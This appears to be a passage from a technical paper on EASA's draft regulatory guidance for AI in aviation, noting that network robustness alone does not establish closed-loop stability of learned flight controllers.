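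The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting rules for AI in aircraft. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a framework that could later extend across aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time, along with advanced automation in which a human may not be present.

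In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects. An applicant must show that the system performs its intended function safely within a declared range of conditions, that the trained model is robust and generalizes to new data, and that someone monitors it in service. The paper does not mention closed-loop stability, but a stability proof could support the first item. A learned controller must also meet existing aviation safety requirements.

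Showing that a network is robust does not show that the closed loop is stable. In neural network verification, robustness usually means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. A network that always outputs zero torque is perfectly robust in this sense, but it cannot keep a pendulum upright.
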